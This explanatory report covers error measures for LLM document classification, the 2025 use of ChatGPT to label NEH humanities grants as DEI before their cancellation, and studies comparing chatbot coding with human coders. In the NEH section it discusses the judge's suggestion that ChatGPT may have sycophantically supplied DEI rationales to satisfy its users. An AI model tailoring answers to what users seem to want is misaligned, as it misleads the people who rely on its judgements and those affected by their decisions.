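# Classifying long documents with large language models: error rates, summaries, prompts and human review

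## Classifying documents with a chatbot, and how errors are counted

Document classification is the task of sorting documents into categories fixed in advance. Often there are only two categories, for documents that meet a criterion and documents that don't, and the criterion is a question such as "is this contract for direct patient care?" Government offices, law firms, hospitals and research teams have long sorted files this way, first with trained readers and later with software that engineers built for one task at a time. Now anyone can paste a document into a general chatbot such as ChatGPT, type a question, and get an answer in seconds, usually with a reason. People act on these answers, but some of them are wrong. Most of the measures used to count these errors are also standard in medical testing, where the same problem is much older.

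### From prompt to label

A chatbot runs on a large language model, a neural network that its developer trained on huge amounts of text to predict how a text continues, and then usually trained further to follow instructions. To classify a document, the user (or a script) combines the criterion, the instructions and the document's text into a prompt. The model computes the probability of each possible continuation, and the label is derived from these probabilities. *TextReasoningBench* (2026), a comparison of prompting methods, defines the predicted label as the y with the highest probability p(y | prompt(x)), where x is the document. The model's parameters stay fixed throughout.

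*BTZSC* (2026), a benchmark for this kind of classification, uses a minimal prompt. It gives the text, lists the options as A, B, C and so on, forbids any explanation, and ends with the words "The correct option is letter", so that the natural continuation is the answer. People who use a chatbot rarely write such strict prompts, and they get back a label with a sentence or two of justification. If the model writes its reasoning before the label, that reasoning becomes part of the text from which it computes the label. A justification written after the label cannot have affected it, and is weak evidence of how the model arrived at it.

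A prompt may also contain a few documents with their correct labels. *Large Language Models for Biomedical Article Classification* (2026) sets out the usual terms, which are "few-shot" for a prompt with such examples and "zero-shot" for a prompt without them. The examples do not change the model itself.

A chatbot classifier is cheap to set up and easy to alter by accident. Haman (2026), in *Can Large Language Models Replace Human Coders?*, found that several of the best low-cost models could label 50,000 short posts for a few dollars. He also points out that agreement rates are hard to interpret unless the researcher locks the model version, the prompt and the sampling settings (which control how much chance enters the output). Changing any of these creates a different classifier, with an error rate that nobody has measured yet. Providers routinely update and withdraw models, so the classifier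 can change without the user doing anything.

The older kind of classifier learns its categories from a large set of documents that people have labelled. Training adjusts the model's parameters until its outputs match those labels as closely as possible. RVL-CDIP, the standard research collection of scanned pages, has 320,000 labelled pages for training, in sixteen categories such as letter, memo and invoice. All of them come from documents made public through litigation against American tobacco companies. Larson and Leach (2026), in *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP*, tested both kinds of classifier on this collection. LayoutLMv3, a model trained on those pages, matched the given label on 94.8% of the test pages. Four general language models, given only the category names and the machine-read text, scored between 57.0% and 67.6%.

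On 1,002 pages from other sources, the same four language models scored between 78.2% and 87.8%. They beat all seven trained models that use only the page image (61.4% to 71.2%), reversing the earlier result, but still trailed the best trained model that uses text (91.0%). Much of the benefit of training therefore comes from familiarity with one particular collection. All four language models are open-weight releases from 2025 or earlier, so their exact scores will become outdated.

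Error rates also depend on the type of label. *State of the Art in Text Classification for South Slavic Languages* (2025) found that most prompted models matched or beat a trained classifier at telling positive from negative sentiment, but most did worse than trained classifiers on genre and topic, where the labels follow specific guidelines. This is roughly what one would expect, because general text contains plenty about what makes a review negative but little or nothing about one agency's own definition of "direct patient care". The model gets that definition only if somebody puts it in the prompt.

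### Counting the errors

A classifier flags a document when it labels it as meeting the criterion. Researchers score a classifier by comparing its flags with reference labels, which they treat as correct for the test. These labels usually come from coders, people who read the documents and agree on a label for each.

Suppose a model classifies 10,000 documents, of which 500 meet the criterion. It flags 90% of those 500 and leaves 90% of the others unflagged. The counts are as follows.

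| | Meets the criterion | Does not meet it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 450 (true positives) | 950 (false positives) | 1,400 |
| Not flagged | 50 (false negatives) | 8,550 (true negatives) | 8,600 |
| Total | 500 | 9,500 | 10,000 |

All the usual measures come from these four cells. TP, FP, FN and TN stand for the true and false positives and negatives.

| Measure | Meaning | Formula | In the example |
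|---|---|---|---|
| Prevalence | share of all documents that meet the criterion | (TP + FN) / all | 500 / 10,000 = 5% |
| Sensitivity, or recall | share of documents meeting the criterion that the model flags | TP / (TP + FN) | 450 / 500 = 90% |
| Specificity | share of documents not meeting it that the model leaves unflagged | TN / (TN + FP) | 8,550 / 9,500 = 90% |
| Precision | share of flagged documents that do meet the criterion | TP / (TP + FP) | 450 / 1,400 = 32% |
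| Accuracy | share of all documents with the right label | (TP + TN) / all | 9,000 / 10,000 = 90% |
| Kappa | agreement beyond what chance would produce | (Po − Pe) / (1 − Pe) | 0.43 |

If 500 of 10,000 documents belong to a category, a model that is "90% accurate" by three different measures correctly flags 90% of those 500, or 450 documents. It also wrongly flags 10% of the other 9,500, or 950 documents, so about two out of every three documents it flags are errors.

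When few documents meet the criterion, accuracy is the least useful figure in the table. A program that flagged nothing would classify 9,500 of the 10,000 documents correctly. Its accuracy would be 95%, higher than the model's, but it would miss all 500 documents that meet the criterion.

Sensitivity is the share that the model flagged among documents known to meet the criterion, and precision (in medicine, the positive predictive value) is the share of flagged documents that meet it. A person holding a flagged document needs to know the precision, but people regularly mistake sensitivity for it. Trevethan (2017), writing about medical screening in *Sensitivity, Specificity, and Predictive Values*, attributes the mistake to confusion of the inverse: dogs generally have four legs, but it does not follow that a four-legged animal is likely to be a dog. One screening test for shoulder pain that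 Trevethan lists had a sensitivity of 96% but a precision of 15%.

Prevalence connects the two:

precision = (sensitivity × prevalence) / (sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence))

With sensitivity and specificity still at 90%, precision would be 90% if half the documents met the criterion, and about 8% if one in a hundred did. Reaching 90% precision at the example's prevalence of 5%, with sensitivity unchanged, would require a specificity of about 99.5%, or at most 50 false positives among the 9,500 documents that don't meet the criterion.

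The error rate is much lower among the 8,600 documents that the model left unflagged, of which only 50, or 0.6%, meet the criterion. If a flag means only that somebody will read the document, the model has cut the reading from 10,000 documents to 1,400 while missing 50, which may be a worthwhile trade-off. But if every flag leads to a cancelled contract, 950 of the cancellations will be mistakes.

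A model's sensitivity and specificity seem to depend on its instructions and on the documents it classifies. An instruction to flag anything doubtful will tend to raise sensitivity and lower specificity, and a collection full of borderline cases will probably lower both. *Foundational Statistical Principles in Medical Research*, like much of medical statistics, treats sensitivity and specificity as stable for a given test, while predictive values change with prevalence. Trevethan is more cautious and writes that sensitivity, specificity and both predictive values depend on how stringent the test is and on the sample that produced them.

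Kappa measures how far the agreement between two labellers exceeds chance. Po is their observed agreement. Here the labellers are the model and the reference labels, so Po equals the accuracy of 0.90. Pe is the agreement expected if each labeller flagged documents at random but at its own actual rate. The reference labels mark 5% of documents and the model flags 14%, so Pe = (0.05 × 0.14) + (0.95 × 0.86) = 0.824. Kappa is then (0.90 − 0.824) / (1 − 0.824), or 0.43. A value of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more than chance would give. The program that flags nothing has a kappa of 0, which is a fairer measure of its performance than its 95% accuracy.

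Kappa can also compare two coders when there are no reference labels. It then measures reliability, meaning whether the coders label documents alike, though they can agree and both be wrong.

Kappa's weakness is that it also changes with prevalence. In *Challenges and Misinterpretations of Cohen's Kappa in Agreement Studies in Ophthalmology*, two examiners agreed on 53 of 60 eyes. In the original data, 52 of the agreements were "yes" and one was "no", and kappa was 0.18. When the researchers rebalanced the agreements to 27 and 26, kappa rose to 0.77, although the examiners still agreed on 88% of the eyes. In the 10,000-document example, the same 90% accuracy would give a kappa of 0.80 if half the documents met the criterion. A kappa reported without the prevalence is therefore hard to interpret, and comparing kappas across collections is risky.

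### Reference labels and the readers behind them

Everything so far assumes that somebody knows which 500 documents meet the criterion. That is a fair assumption for "does this file contain a signature?" but not for "is this contract for direct patient care?" A contract for nurses on a ward plainly qualifies, and a contract for mowing the hospital lawn plainly does not. But a contract to maintain infusion pumps, or to interpret for deaf patients during appointments, could go either way, and two competent people who have read it closely may still disagree. People tend to call such criteria nuanced, which often means that nobody has yet decided how to classify the hard cases.

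RVL-CDIP's creators never published definitions of its sixteen categories, so Larson and Leach had to write their own before they could audit the labels. Some of their rules are conventions. For instance, scanned cheques appeared under both "budget" and "invoice", and Larson and Leach assigned them to "budget" because cheques made up 8.8% of the budget pages they had reviewed and only 3.8% of the invoices.

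Once the rules were written, seven student volunteers spent about two years checking all 400,000 labels and found an error rate of about 10.5%. The rate was 1.5% for resumes and 31.3% for letters, largely because the line between a letter and a memo is unclear. Some of the errors were on pages with no single correct label, since 5.2% of all pages fitted none of the sixteen categories and 1.5% fitted more than one. The auditors' judgements are not definitive either, because they sometimes disagreed with one another. On a sample of 1,500 pages, their agreement was 0.74, measured by a version of kappa for more than two labellers.

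Classifiers trained on the original labels also learned the errors in them. On the 1,166 test pages whose category the audit corrected, LayoutLMv3 gave the original label 75.8% of the time and the corrected one 15.7%. Scoring against the original labels counts these repeated errors as correct answers.

Readers can disagree for several reasons. *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (Chew, Eckman and colleagues, 2026) treats a label as a measurement. Some disagreement comes from errors around a shared truth: an item can be hard for everyone, a coder can have steady habits such as strictness, and anyone can slip when tired. But a coder may also have a stable interpretation of their own, which need not be a mistake. This is written as μᵢⱼ = μⱼ + δᵢⱼ, where μᵢⱼ is the label coder i considers right for item j, μⱼ is the shared interpretation, and δᵢⱼ is that coder's departure from it.

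The researchers tested the framework on 500 pairs of sentences. Four annotators had judged whether the second sentence in each pair followed from the first, and two months later they reviewed the pooled labels and explanations, including their own. The odds of departing from the consensus label were about nine times as high on ambiguous items as on the rest, though this is partly circular because the researchers used the pattern of annotations to identify ambiguous items. The annotators were also, if anything, less likely to reject their own earlier labels on ambiguous items than on the rest. That is harder to attribute to how the items were identified, and it suggests that many departures from consensus were readings the annotators were prepared to defend.

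A test still needs one label per document, and each way of choosing that label has a drawback. *Rethinking Ground Truth* (2026) objects that in subjective tasks, such as detecting hate speech, a majority vote can impose the majority's reading and hide the ambiguity. A majority vote can also mislead people choosing between models. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels* (2025) studied models that rate the output of other AI systems, and found that the usual practice of scoring them against a single merged label could select a model that performed as much as 34% worse than one chosen by other methods. Haman kept only posts on which three strong models all agreed, then checked the labels himself. He describes the result as a high-consensus reference and says explicitly that it is not objective truth. His scores apply to clearly classifiable posts, because the test leaves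 out the borderline ones, where a real classification is most likely to go wrong.

Even a small error rate in the reference labels can badly distort a model's score when few documents meet the criterion. In the earlier example of 10,000 documents, a perfect model would flag exactly the 500 that meet the criterion. If the coders also labeled those 500 correctly but wrongly marked 2% of the other 9,500 as meeting it, the reference labels would count 690 documents as meeting the criterion. The model's measured sensitivity would be 500 out of 690, or 72%, and an evaluator could not tell from the score that the coders' errors caused the missing 28%.

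### Where errors enter

A wrong final decision about a document can start at any of four points. The criterion may not settle hard cases, so careful readers disagree, or the same model gives different answers when the prompt is reworded. The text supplied may be incomplete or garbled. In Larson and Leach's tests on handwritten pages from outside RVL-CDIP, one hosted classifier was right 80% of the time from the page image and 22% of the time from machine-read text. The model may misjudge the document even with a clear criterion and the full text. Finally, the reviewer, who looks at a case after the model has labelled it, may accept a label that their own reading should have led them to reject, which is called automation bias.

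## How ChatGPT was used to select humanities grants for cancellation in 2025

In March 2025 two US government officials used ChatGPT to label more than a thousand humanities grants, and by 3 April they had cancelled most of them. They gave ChatGPT a short description of each grant instead of the application, and did not define the criterion for the labels. Grant recipients sued, and the lawsuit made the prompt, the spreadsheets and the officials' testimony public, so outsiders can follow the classification from the first list to the final decision.

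The grants came from the National Endowment for the Humanities (NEH), a federal agency that Congress created in 1965 to support work in history, literature, philosophy and related fields. The main account of what happened is McMahon's *Opinion and Order Granting Plaintiffs’ Motion for Summary Judgment*, in which Colleen McMahon, a federal judge in New York, ruled for the grant recipients on 7 May 2026. She decided the case without a trial, using documents and sworn testimony, and the government admitted several of the relevant facts, including the missing definition.

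### From staff ratings to cancellation lists

NEH grants normally pass through expert panels, staff recommendations and an advisory council before the agency's chair approves them. The agency rarely cancelled a grant after approving it. Adam Wolfson, a senior official who had worked there for about two decades, could recall only "a couple" of cases, in which the recipients had broken the terms of their grants.

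In January 2025 President Trump ordered agencies to end, as far as the law allowed, grants connected with diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI), a loose term for efforts to include groups that have faced discrimination. His orders also covered environmental justice and "gender ideology". Staff at the National Endowment for the Humanities (NEH) reviewed awards made since January 2021 and rated each one's connection to these subjects as "low", "medium", "high" or "not applicable". Michael McDonald, then the acting chairman, testified that the purpose was to identify grants for possible termination, but a rating did not by itself cancel a grant.

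On 12 March, Justin Fox and Nate Cavanaugh met the agency's leaders. Both worked for the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), an office Trump had set up to cut spending, and neither had administered grants or judged humanities projects. Fox had already searched the grant descriptions for a list of words he called "Detection Codes", including "tribal", "immigrants", "equality", "melting pot", "citizenship" and "gay". He had also made a spreadsheet with categories called "Craziest Grants" and "Other Bad Grants", labels he later admitted were subjective. The "Craziest Grants" included one for a virtual reality project about Indigenous knowledge at Mesa Verde National Park.

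Wolfson sent the staff ratings the next day. The American Council of Learned Societies (ACLS), one of the plaintiffs, has published a list of the court exhibits with short descriptions. According to that list (ACLS, 2026), Fox marked every grant that the staff had flagged as involving DEI, which suggests that the difference between "low" and "high" ratings no longer mattered.

Fox then looked for more grants to cancel among those the staff had rated "not applicable". He submitted 1,162 descriptions to ChatGPT, each with the same question: "Does the following relate at all to DEI?" He told it to respond "factually" in less than 120 characters, beginning with "Yes." or "No." followed by a brief explanation. The exhibit list includes one further instruction, which McMahon does not quote, to avoid the phrases "this initiative" and "this description".

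Fox testified that he did not know how ChatGPT interpreted the term DEI. He and Cavanaugh did not open the applications or look at project websites. Cavanaugh said he thought the spreadsheet gave "a thorough description" of each grant.

Fox combined ChatGPT's answers and the staff ratings in lists with a yes-or-no column for DEI and a column for the "DEI Rationale". About 1,477 grants ended up on the lists to cancel. Only about 40 grants from the Biden years remained, most of them archival projects such as the papers of George Washington and Thomas Jefferson.

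McMahon counts 1,057 grants that DOGE identified as related to DEI and terminated for that reason alone. The final lists combined ChatGPT's labels with the staff's, so this figure is not the number of times ChatGPT answered "Yes".

### Three wrong labels and what could have caused them

Many of ChatGPT's labels are hard to defend under any ordinary meaning of DEI. The causes suggested here are guesses based on the wording. Testing them would require rerunning the same model with the prompt or the description changed, but McMahon does not say which version of ChatGPT Fox used.

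A history project called "How the City Became Plastic" studied how an industry coalition worked to "convince, cajole, or force municipal government officials" to rewrite building and waste codes between 1950 and 1980. ChatGPT answered "Yes", explained that the project "highlights how the plastics industry influenced municipal government officials to favor plastics", and ended with "#DEI".

The reason is a fair summary of the description, but it contains nothing about diversity, equity or inclusion. Fox had told ChatGPT to put the label first, so after writing "Yes" the model had to continue with something, and a summary of the project was the obvious material. The "Yes" may have come from the words "at all", which set a very low threshold, or from phrases in the description such as "shifting power dynamics", which also appear in writing about social justice. The hashtag looks like the style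 of a social media post, and the character limit may have encouraged it.

This answer also broke two of Fox's instructions by running to more than 170 characters and beginning with "This description". Either ChatGPT did not follow the prompt, or Fox used a different version for some rows, in which case the 1,162 labels did not all come from the same classifier.

Another project aimed to recover ancient writings attributed to Moses but left out of the Hebrew Bible, using multispectral imaging to read damaged pages. McMahon reports that the rationale was a single sentence linking the project to "Jewish thought". The likely trigger was the description's mention of a religious and ethnic group. Without a definition of DEI, a model can treat any such mention as related to DEI, even if the project only deciphers old manuscripts.

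Two grants about veterans fit this explanation. ChatGPT answered "Yes" for a discussion series on the experiences of Chinese American veterans, and "No" for a programme in which veterans and others in West Texas would read literature about war. The projects differed in other ways, so this is not a controlled test, but the reason given for the "Yes" was that the series would recognise the contributions of Chinese American veterans.

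The third project would have digitised flap books from a medical history library at the University of Minnesota. These books have paper parts that readers lift, and the project aimed to keep them interactive on screen. ChatGPT's reason was that the project addressed a gap in digitisation practices, "promoting inclusivity in digitization efforts".

The model seems to have classed wider access to the books as "inclusivity", and inclusivity as DEI. It also classed a plan to digitise old Boston Pops concert recordings as DEI, on the ground that sharing cultural heritage promotes inclusion. Grant writers also use this vocabulary themselves. A whaling museum had described its planned exhibit as "inclusive", among several other adjectives, and ChatGPT's stated reason for flagging the grant was the "inclusive and impactful experience". A single adjective carries much more weight in a description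 of a few lines than in a full application with pages about whales.

### Where the human checks failed

Fox called ChatGPT's answers an "intermediary step", which implies that a person made the decision. But neither he nor the government's lawyers could name one grant where he had read ChatGPT's rationale, disagreed with it and not cancelled the grant.

Fox's own reading of a description sometimes led him to the same answer as ChatGPT, so automation bias does not explain every case. Asked about a documentary on the Colfax Massacre, an episode of anti-Black violence during Reconstruction, he said that he agreed with ChatGPT's "Yes" because the film was "focused on a singular race". He also defended the label on a film about Jewish women's slave labour during the Holocaust. Asking him to check these labels more carefully would probably not have changed them.

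McDonald was in a better position to object because he ran the agency and knew its work. He received the spreadsheet of rationales, but nobody told him that ChatGPT had written them. He testified that he did not consider AI an appropriate tool for identifying grants to terminate. When lawyers showed him examples, he said that the flap-book rationale "mischaracterizes the grant" and that several other grants, including the Colfax documentary, did not involve DEI.

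McDonald had noticed the problem at the time. On 1 April he wrote to Fox that where the rationale "makes clear that there is no DEI component", cancelling the grant was not justified. He later explained that some rationales gave too little basis for the label. A reviewer needs the power to change the outcome, which McDonald lacked. In the same email he conceded that "it's your decision", and Cavanaugh testified that he and Fox "both rejected" the recommendation.

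His email also shows that a better classifier would not have saved most of the grants. Wolfson testified that Fox and Cavanaugh made clear they also wanted to cancel grants that did not fit the new administration's priorities. Cavanaugh's first spreadsheet was titled "Biden Grants", and McDonald understood the aim to be "a clean slate". If 1,057 of the roughly 1,477 grants on the lists carried a DEI label, about 400 did not. McMahon certified a separate subclass of plaintiffs whose grants DOGE had cancelled without that label.

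ChatGPT's answers therefore counted mostly against grants. Cavanaugh confirmed that a grant related to DEI could not be on the list to keep, but a "No" gave a grant little protection. DOGE spared fewer than 3% of the grants on its combined lists, so even perfect labels would have changed few outcomes unless the people deciding had been willing to spare grants because ChatGPT answered "No".

The speed of the process made checking harder. Cavanaugh said DOGE tried to act quickly so that government employees could not stall. On 31 March Fox told McDonald that there was "pressure from the top", though Cavanaugh later testified that the White House had put no such pressure on them and that the message was a tactic.

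The notices carried McDonald's typed signature, which DOGE staff had added. In the version McMahon reproduces, the stated reason was that the agency was redirecting its funds to further the President's agenda. The notice did not mention DEI or the individual project, so the recipients, who knew their projects best, had no label to contest.

### What the court decided, and what it only suggested

McMahon held that the cancellations were unlawful on three grounds:

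- DOGE had discriminated by viewpoint, and by perceived association with the Biden administration, in violation of the First Amendment.
- It had used race, religion, sex and other protected characteristics to select grants, in violation of the equal protection guarantee that courts read into the Fifth Amendment.
- It had no authority from Congress to select or terminate NEH grants at all.

None of these holdings depends on how accurate ChatGPT was. McMahon plainly thought many of the labels absurd, but she wrote that "it did not matter whether the characterization was correct", because the harm came from using the label as a reason to cancel. The government would have been in much the same legal position if the model had applied a careful definition of DEI without error. The plaintiffs' claim most closely related to classification quality was that mass cancellation without individual consideration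 was arbitrary and capricious. McMahon did not decide that claim because the plaintiffs had already won on other grounds and her jurisdiction over it was in doubt.

According to McMahon, the government argued that DOGE had carried out lawful presidential orders, and that an elected administration may change priorities, reward merit and cut waste. It maintained that McDonald had made the final decisions, and he testified that he was "the final decider". It also argued that the government need not pay for every kind of speech, and that a dispute over cancelled grants was a contract dispute that belonged in another court. It denied that DOGE had chosen grants for cancellation based on protected characteristics.

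McMahon accepted that a new administration may set lawful priorities for future grants. She rejected the government's other arguments because the evidence showed that DOGE had drawn up the lists, overruled McDonald and sent the notices, and because Congress had told NEH to support some of the subjects that DOGE treated as disqualifying.

The government also suggested that any viewpoint discrimination came from ChatGPT, since Fox had used it only to show how a grant might relate to DEI. McMahon ruled that the classifications were the government's own because DOGE had selected the tool, written the prompt and adopted the answers.

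She ordered the government to rescind the termination notices, but did not order it to pay out the money immediately. The government appealed on 6 July 2026, and according to ACLS it must comply with the ruling during the appeal. A higher court could still overturn her legal conclusions, but that would not change the facts about the prompt and the missing definition.

McMahon wrote that it "would hardly be surprising" if ChatGPT had inferred from the repeated requests that Fox and Cavanaugh wanted reasons to call grants DEI, and had supplied them to satisfy the user. AI researchers call this tendency sycophancy, and it is a real possibility here. But her evidence was the poor quality of the rationales, and the words "at all" in the prompt and the lack of a definition of DEI could also explain that. Fox did not indicate in his question which answer he wanted, and ChatGPT did sometimes answer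 "No".

ChatGPT could have inferred something from repetition only if Fox sent the descriptions in one long conversation rather than separately, and McMahon does not say which he did. A simple test would be to submit the same descriptions with a prompt that suggests the user hopes to keep the grants, and count how many labels change.

### Why nobody can give an error rate

Measuring an error rate requires reference labels, which in this case depend on a definition of DEI. Fox, McDonald and McMahon each had a different idea of what DEI covered. When asked how he decided what counted as a minority, Fox said that it meant a focus on "any ethnicity, culture, gender". McMahon treated DEI as the view that excluding historically disadvantaged groups is undesirable. McDonald gave no general definition in the testimony that McMahon quotes, but he rejected labels that Fox accepted.

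The error rate of these labels could be very low or very high, depending on the standard used to judge them. The Colfax documentary is a true positive by Fox's standard and a false positive by McDonald's. The "Yes" for the Moses project might also be correct by Fox's standard, since the project concerns Jewish culture. If the question is read literally, as whether a project relates "at all" to diversity, equity or inclusion, a determined reader could defend nearly every "Yes".

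The examples in the ruling show that ChatGPT produced more than a handful of bad labels, but they cannot show what share of the labels were bad, because the plaintiffs and the judge picked them from more than a thousand rows to make a point. They show even less about false negatives, because nearly all of them are grants that ChatGPT flagged, and nobody in the case had much reason to look for DEI projects it had missed.

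The staff ratings are the nearest thing to reference labels, but they allow only half of a comparison. On McMahon's account, Fox ran ChatGPT on the grants that the staff had rated "not applicable", and the exhibit list indicates that he simply marked the others as DEI. With the staff ratings as the reference, the table looks like this:

| | Staff saw a relation | Staff rated "not applicable" |
|---|---|---|
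| ChatGPT answered "Yes" | no data | part of the 1,162 |
| ChatGPT answered "No" | no data | the rest of the 1,162 |

The right-hand column gives a specificity (the "No" answers divided by 1,162), but the left-hand column is empty, so sensitivity can't be calculated. Every "Yes" is a false positive by this standard, so precision would be zero whatever ChatGPT did. Kappa would also be zero, unless ChatGPT had answered "No" every time, because the staff gave all 1,162 grants the same label.

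Even the specificity would be hard to interpret, because the staff and ChatGPT judged the grants by different criteria. The staff rated how strongly a grant related to DEI, environmental justice or gender ideology, while Fox asked ChatGPT whether it related to DEI at all. A "Yes" on a grant that the staff had rated "not applicable" could result from a mistake by ChatGPT or the staff, or from Fox's looser question.

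ACLS's *Federal Judge Rules to Restore National Endowment of the Arts Funding* (2026) notes that the spreadsheets of staff ratings and of DOGE's review are both public. A researcher could therefore count the "Yes" answers and run Fox's prompt on the grants that the staff did flag to get the missing answers, though a current model might not answer as the 2025 one would have. This would measure ChatGPT's agreement with the staff. To measure its error rate, people would have to write a definition of DEI, read a random sample of the full applications and label them without seeing ChatGPT's answers.

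## How well chatbots agree with human readers

Nobody compared ChatGPT's labels for the NEH grants with those of careful readers, but researchers have made such comparisons for other documents. The chatbots' performance ranged from close to that of trained coders to slightly better than guessing, depending on the question, the documents and the model.

A model's agreement with people means little unless we know how often people agree with each other. If two trained coders give 95% of documents the same label, a model that matches them on 80% is clearly worse than a trained coder. If two experts barely agree, a model that barely agrees with either of them may be doing about as well as a third expert would, but such low agreement is a reason to doubt the labels from all three.

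### Results close to those of trained coders

The best evidence for automation comes from humanitarian work. Aid organisations collect more interviews than their staff can read, and sort the answers by the need each person describes. In *Can Large Language Models Reliably Code Qualitative Humanitarian Data?*, Marston, Kreutzer and colleagues (2026) tested 20 models in 46 configurations on 150 transcripts. Each transcript recorded an answer to a question about what a household in a refugee camp still needed.

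Two experienced coders independently chose the main need in each transcript from nine categories, including food, medical treatment, physical safety, "inclusivity" (meaning discrimination or exclusion) and "other". A lead researcher settled their disagreements. The models received the same codebook (the written rules that define each category) and labelled every transcript seven times, with the most frequent answer used as the final label.

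The researchers measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which, like kappa, corrects for chance. By convention, an alpha of 0.80 counts as reliable. The two coders scored 0.938 with each other. Of the 46 configurations, 32 scored at least 0.80 against the final labels. Scores ranged from 0.169 for Mistral Large 3 to 0.922 for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro.

The top two figures are close but measure different things. The 0.938 compares one coder with the other, while the 0.922 compares a model with labels in which the coders' disagreements had already been resolved. The coders disagreed on 8 of the 150 transcripts (5.3%). If the lead researcher always sided with one of them, the average coder matched the final labels on about 97% of transcripts (roughly 4 errors), against 92.6% for Gemini (roughly 11 errors). This second comparison favors the coders, because the final labels were based on their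 own. The gap is small in both comparisons.

Most of Gemini's errors were also mild. In 6.6% of cases it chose a need that the coders had rated important but secondary, and in only 0.9% it chose one with no basis in the transcript. Weaker models sometimes relied on keywords, for instance labelling a transcript "education" because it mentioned children.

Results depended on the settings as well as the model. Many models have a "reasoning" mode, in which they generate intermediate steps before the answer. Turning it on raised Claude Sonnet 4.5's score from 0.651 to 0.838 and Claude Opus 4.6's from 0.815 to 0.853. A user who turns it off to save money may therefore get noticeably worse classifications from the same model.

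Marston and colleagues argue that two experienced coders with a good codebook are a demanding standard. Programme staff in the field often do this work under time pressure and with little training, and the best models may be more consistent than they are. That is plausible, but the study did not test such staff.

Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the synthetic transcripts in English to the researchers' specifications, which called for many indirect and irrelevant answers. The coders found the transcripts realistic and hard to classify, but real interviews add dialect, translation errors and distress. Opus was also one of the models tested, though several others beat it. KoboToolbox, which ran the study, offers AI coding in its data-collection software and so has an interest in the result. It reported all 46 results, including the bad ones, and kept the coders out of prompt development. The study had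 not been peer reviewed.

Haman reports even higher agreement on easier texts. In September 2025 he tested 59 mostly low-cost models on 1,000 synthetic posts of about 80 words, each commenting on academic research. The posts fell into five categories: sincere praise, serious criticism, sarcastic criticism, neutral questions and descriptions of procedure. The ten best models agreed with the reference labels on 97.2% to 99.8% of posts. GPT-3.5 Turbo, the model behind early ChatGPT, agreed on 79.6% of the half of the posts that was balanced across categories. Older studies that tested only models of that generation may therefore understate how well current models perform.

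However, three stronger models, not human coders, supplied the reference labels, so the scores show that cheap models can reproduce expensive models' judgements on clear cases. The four highest scores went to Gemini models. Another Gemini model had written half of the posts and voted on the labels, so similarities between Gemini models may have raised those scores slightly.

Averaged over all 59 models, sensitivity was only 52% for sarcastic criticism, compared with between 93% and 96% for the other four categories. One post praised a study for a result that held up in every analysis "provided participant 12 remains in the sample", and only 12 of the 59 models detected the sarcasm. The best quarter of the models detected more than 92% of the sarcastic posts, while the worst quarter detected 14% or fewer. Choosing the right model solves most of this problem, at least for sarcasm that three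 strong models all detect.

Results on real texts are usually lower, but some are still good. Marston and colleagues cite a study by Jennings and colleagues in which GPT-4o applied a codebook to transcripts from medical education. It agreed with people 96% of the time, with an average kappa of 0.71. The kappa is probably lower because most of the codes were rare. When GPT-4 had to invent its own categories in the same study, only 31% matched those people had devised. Haman's survey of earlier work includes a study by Törnberg in which GPT-4 labelled political messages on Twitter more accurately than experts and paid crowd workers.

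### Court cases and unwritten conventions

In *Assessing the Reliability of Large Language Models for Deductive Qualitative Coding*, Hila and Hauser (2025) asked ChatGPT to sort summaries of US Supreme Court cases into 21 policy topics, such as health, energy and immigration. The reference labels came from the Comparative Agendas Project, an academic network whose coders track which issues governments and courts deal with. The test used 30 samples of 50 summaries, and the models included GPT-4o, GPT-4.5 and o1, which are now old.

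When ChatGPT was given only the names of the topics, it matched the human label on 50% of cases, with a kappa of 0.35. Step-by-step instructions and corrections on practice cases raised agreement to 77.5% and kappa to 0.74. RoBERTa, a much smaller language model that Hila and Hauser trained on labelled cases from the same collection, did almost the same (79% and 0.75).

Without detailed guidance, ChatGPT tended to choose the broadest topic that fitted. It put more cases under "Law and Crime" than the human coders did, since every Supreme Court case involves law. Hila and Hauser eventually told it to use that label only when no other topic clearly applied. Almost anything can fit a broad category, as happened with DEI when Fox asked whether a grant related to it "at all".

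Results also differ widely between topics, which an overall score does not show. Each topic can be treated as a separate yes-or-no criterion, such as "is this case about health?" The table shows results for six topics under the better procedure. The specificities are calculated from the precision, sensitivity and case counts that Hila and Hauser report.

| Topic | Cases (of 1,500) | Sensitivity | Specificity | Precision |
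|---|---|---|---|---|
| Energy | 29 | 100% | 99.9% | 97% |
| Law and Crime | 415 | 83% | 96.8% | 91% |
| Civil Rights | 204 | 78% | 96.5% | 78% |
| Health | 30 | 70% | 99.3% | 66% |
| Government Operations | 88 | 67% | 97.6% | 63% |
| Foreign Trade | 30 | 50% | 99.7% | 79% |

Specificity is above 96% in every row, but a third of the "health" flags are wrong because so few cases are about health. Someone who used ChatGPT to collect the health cases would miss 9 of the 30 and include 11 from other categories.

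ChatGPT made many of these errors because it had no access to the human coders' conventions. The coders put tax cases under "Macroeconomics", and usually put labour disputes in the entertainment industry under "Culture". In one case, courts had fined a union for contempt during a labour dispute while the government was running the coal mines. The reference label was "Energy", but ChatGPT chose "Labor", as I suspect most readers would have.

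Hila and Hauser found that the text supported the "wrong" label in the vast majority of such cases. A score against these labels therefore reflects both how well ChatGPT understood the case and how well it guessed the coders' habits. Without a figure for how often the human coders agreed with each other on these summaries, we also can't tell how close a kappa of 0.74 comes to human agreement.

### Grant applications

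Judging whether a research proposal deserves money is much harder than naming its topic, and experts often disagree about it. In *Scoring Grant Applications with Large Language Models*, Thelwall, Pride and colleagues (2026) compared six models with the academics who had assessed 2,267 applications to two UK research councils in 2023. One council funds social science and the other engineering and physical science. The assessors scored each application from 1 to 6. Funding panel members then scored the applications that had done well enough to reach them.

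The models' scores were too high and too close together to use directly. In one call for applications, the assessors' average scores had a mean of 4.37 and a standard deviation of 0.82, while the scores from the best model, Google's Gemma 3 27B, had a mean of 4.70 and a standard deviation of 0.29. If both sets roughly follow a bell curve, rejecting every application that scored below 4 would remove about a third of them using the assessors' scores and about 1% using the model's.

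Thelwall and colleagues therefore compared rankings using Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 if two people put the applications in the same order and 0 if their orders are unrelated. The results for Gemma below are averages over the four calls.

| | With Gemma | Between the people themselves |
|---|---|---|
| Average score of the assessors | 0.26 | – |
| Individual assessors | 0.19 | 0.24 |
| Average score of the panel members | 0.17 | – |
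| Individual panel members | 0.14 | 0.38 |

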